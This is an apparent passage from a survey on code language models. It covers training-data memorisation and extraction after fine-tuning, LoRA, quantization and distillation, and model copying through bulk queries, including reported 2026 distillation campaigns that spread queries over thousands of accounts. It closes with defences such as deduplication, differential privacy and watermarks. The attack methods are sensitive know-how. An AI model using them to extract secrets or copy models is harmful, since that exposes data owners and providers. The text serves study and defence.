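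| Times the passage appeared | 3B model | 7B model | 15B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 4.9% (+2.5) | 6.1% (+4.2) | 7.5% (+5.2) |
| Twice | 23.7% (+17.2) | 23.8% (+18.1) | 35.2% (+27.7) |
| Three times | 45.1% (+32.9) | 45.0% (+34.8) | 54.4% (+41.7) |
| More than three times | 63.1% (+36.8) | 57.8% (+32.9) | 60.9% (+30.9) |

Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more prone to leaking fine-tuning data, but their results support this only for passages that appeared more than three times. For the other passages, the largest model's leak rate rose most. Repetition had a much stronger effect than model size, and code repeats sensitive text when, for example, a password is copied into several configuration files.

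Fine-tuning also made the older pre-training data harder to extract. With 100-token prompts, the 15B model's extraction rate fell from 45.5% to 15.5%. The drop is 30 percentage points, or about two thirds of the original rate, though the paper describes it as 30% of the samples. The model may still retain much of the data, because the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with the original text, fell only from 71.4% to 54.4%. The test also used only each model's most probable continuation, so an attacker who sampled many continuations might recover more.

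The studies that compare LoRA with full fine-tuning use ordinary text rather than code, and most find that LoRA leaks less about the training data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tuned models on news articles and set its test to wrongly flag 1% of unseen articles as training data. The test identified 82.6% of the training articles when GPT-2 was fully tuned and 1.5% when it was tuned with LoRA. For GPT-2-XL, the rates were 98.6% and 7.7%. LoRA made less difference for Llama-2, cutting the rate about sixfold.

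LoRA seems to memorise less than full fine-tuning, and not simply because it learns less. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared the two methods throughout the tuning of Llama 3.2 3B and found that LoRA memorised less at similar accuracy. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found almost no copied text in LoRA-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 3 models. But *Fragments to Facts* (2025), which tests whether an attacker can infer fragments of a training record, found only a modest difference between the two methods.

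For code, the natural next experiment is to repeat Salerno's extraction test with LoRA, especially on repeated passages. Sharing an adapter also gives attackers an advantage that these comparisons may not measure. Anyone can detach the adapter and use the base model as a reference model for membership inference. The base model is almost ideal for this because it differs from the tuned model only in the tuning.

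### What compression keeps

Haque and colleagues report that quantization significantly reduces the risk of membership inference. At 8 bits, the reduction is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. In one typical case the AUC fell from 64.91% to 64.80%, and the largest relative drop was about 0.2%. At 4 bits, the AUC of the reference-model test fell from 67.11% to 60.39% on Pythia-410M, but on Pythia-1.4B, the largest Pythia, the same test lost only 2.4% of its AUC. The compression-based test, the most effective of the four, lost 1.1% on average.

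Membership inference also understates what an attacker can do with a memorised passage. In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) measured extraction directly, using English text that Pythia models were known to have memorised. Each model received 32 tokens and had to produce the next 32 exactly.

| Model | Reproduced before quantization | At 8 bits | At 4 bits (NF4) | Increase in perplexity at 4 bits |
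|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 75.6% | 73.4% | 29.4% | 41% |
| Pythia-410M | 83.4% | 81.0% | 22.8% | 73% |
| Pythia-1B | 83.0% | 82.6% | 59.6% | 4% |

The 1B model kept 72% of its memorised passages at 4 bits and lost little general ability. Sasi concludes that quantization erases memorised text faster than it reduces general ability, but much of that difference may come from the strict test, which requires all 32 tokens to survive. If each token has a 99% chance of surviving quantization, all 32 survive 72% of the time. Sasi also writes that the surviving share grows with model size, but across the three models it fell from 39% to 27% and then rose to 72% as size increased, and three models are too few to establish a trend. Whether or not these claims hold, a 4-bit model can still reproduce most of what it memorised.

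Quantization can restore information that a team has tried to remove through unlearning, which trains a finished model to stop producing chosen content, such as a leaked key. Sasi cites a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which quantizing an unlearned model brought back knowledge that had seemed to be gone. A likely explanation is the same rounding that hides malicious behaviour in quantization attacks. If unlearning changes the weights too little to affect how they round, quantization undoes it. A team that has unlearned a secret should therefore repeat the extraction test on the compressed model.

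*Pruning as a Defense* (2025) reports that pruning reduces memorisation in general language models. But pruning can also seriously damage a code model's ordinary performance, as d'Aloisio and colleagues found when they tested CodeBERT's summaries, so a team would need to check how much performance the model loses as memorisation falls.

Distillation should pass on less memorised text, because the student is not trained directly on the teacher's training data. The student can still learn a memorised passage if a distillation prompt causes the teacher to output it. Licence notices and common configuration tables are the most likely to be passed on, because many ordinary prompts can elicit them.

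### Copying a model through its answers

The same process lets an outsider copy a model without permission. The outsider sends the model many prompts, keeps the good answers and fine-tunes a smaller model on them. This requires no access to the original model's weights or training data.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, tried to copy three skills from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They gave it prompts from a public dataset, discarded answers that were the wrong length or did not parse as code, and trained the 220-million-parameter model CodeT5 on the rest. For comparison, they trained another CodeT5 on the dataset's own answers. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure similarity to reference answers, using CodeBLEU for programs and BLEU for summaries.

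| Skill | Queries | CodeT5 trained on public answers | CodeT5 trained on the target's answers | Target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | 2,000 | 11.5 | 24.8 | 27.5 |
| Translating Java to C# | 10,000 | 27.2 | 72.2 | about 69 |
| Summarising code | 8,000 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 12.9 |

Copying worked best for translation, but only when each prompt included a few worked examples. Without them, the copy scored 36.3. For summaries, training on the target's answers worked hardly better than training on the public ones, and the copy beat the target mainly because the target, text-davinci-003, wrote longer summaries than the short reference answers. Li and colleagues describe the copies as comparable to the target or better, but the scores measure only resemblance to reference answers on three narrow tasks, not whether the programs worked.

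The attack was cheap. Training the copy took under five and a half hours on average, on a machine with four data-centre graphics cards. Li and colleagues quote a price of $0.03 per 1,000 tokens and $0.0003 per query for another commercial model of the time. At those prices, 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each would cost about $63. Attackers can now use QLoRA to tune a much larger student model on one card, so hardware is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023.

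A copied model can also help with other attacks. Li and colleagues used theirs to find inputs that misled the original model when it wrote summaries, and they found up to 9.5% more of these inputs than earlier methods did.

### Reports of large-scale copying in 2026

AI companies now describe copying on a far larger scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Coding was a target of the two larger campaigns. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee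 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect answers.

In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic originally named. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that hide where requests come from, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

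These accounts come from the companies that lost the data and from their government. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. Its traffic records are good evidence that someone collected answers in bulk, but they can't show how much the resulting models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that the disclosures do not measure how much China's wider AI industry relies on the practice.

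### Cleaning the data

Removing duplicates before training is the most direct defence against extraction, since passages that appeared only once rarely leaked in Salerno's tests. Removing textual copies does less to stop a model from reproducing a function's logic in different words. In Meeus and colleagues' Python data, the functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced this way had an average of 83 near-equivalents in the training set, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. Most of these near-equivalents looked different as text, so developers trying to remove them would have to compare functions by meaning, for example with embeddings.

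A team should also scan its data for secrets and replace any it finds. Attackers already use the same kind of scanner on public software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys with TruffleHog. Someone who can search the source directly has little reason to query a model, so extraction is a greater threat to private code and to secrets that their owners have since deleted. Deleting a key from a repository does not remove it from a trained model, so the owner also needs to revoke the key.

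### Private tuning

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one example, and any set of possible results $S$, the training procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure. With $\varepsilon = 1$, including an example can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is nearly 3,000, so calling a model "private" means little without giving the value of $\varepsilon$.

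To meet this condition, training computes a separate gradient for each example, shrinks any that exceed a fixed length, and adds random noise to their sum. The noise lowers accuracy, most of all on details that appear in only a few examples. This makes it harder for the model to memorize a key that appears in one file, but also harder to learn the correct use of a company's rarely called internal library, which may be what the team wanted it to learn.

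LoRA can reduce this drawback of private tuning, because the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, LoRA at rank 16 trains 1/128 as many parameters as full fine-tuning, so the noise is about 11 times shorter. Private tuning also needs deduplication, because the guarantee covers only one example. For a key that appears in ten examples, $\varepsilon$ becomes ten times as large.

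### Watermarks and limits on queries

A provider that cannot prevent copying may still want to prove it. In a common form of watermark, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the generator slightly favours tokens from the "green" half. A detector with the key counts the green tokens $g$ among $T$ tokens:

$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

If 130 of 200 tokens are green, $z$ is 4.2, which would almost never happen by chance. Code is harder to watermark than prose because its grammar often leaves only one possible next token. Suppose 150 of the 200 tokens are forced and half of those happen to be green. Even if the generator makes 40 of the other 50 green, the total is 115 and $z$ is only 2.1. Renaming variables or reformatting the code weakens the signal further.

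A student model trained on many watermarked answers may also produce green tokens more often, which would give the provider evidence of copying. Owners of training data can also mark their code. CoProtector, a 2022 proposal that Al-Kaswan cites, uses data poisoning to protect open-source code against unauthorised training.

Attackers can easily evade per-account query limits by spreading their queries over many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February involved 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account, which could pass for ordinary use. At that rate, Li's 10,000 translation queries would require only 15 accounts. Hiding the model's probabilities would not have stopped Li's attack either, because it used only the text of the answers.

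Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of near-identical prompts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that newer methods have cut the data copiers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Copiers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale describes as harder to stop. Those conversations would look like ordinary use in the provider's own traffic.
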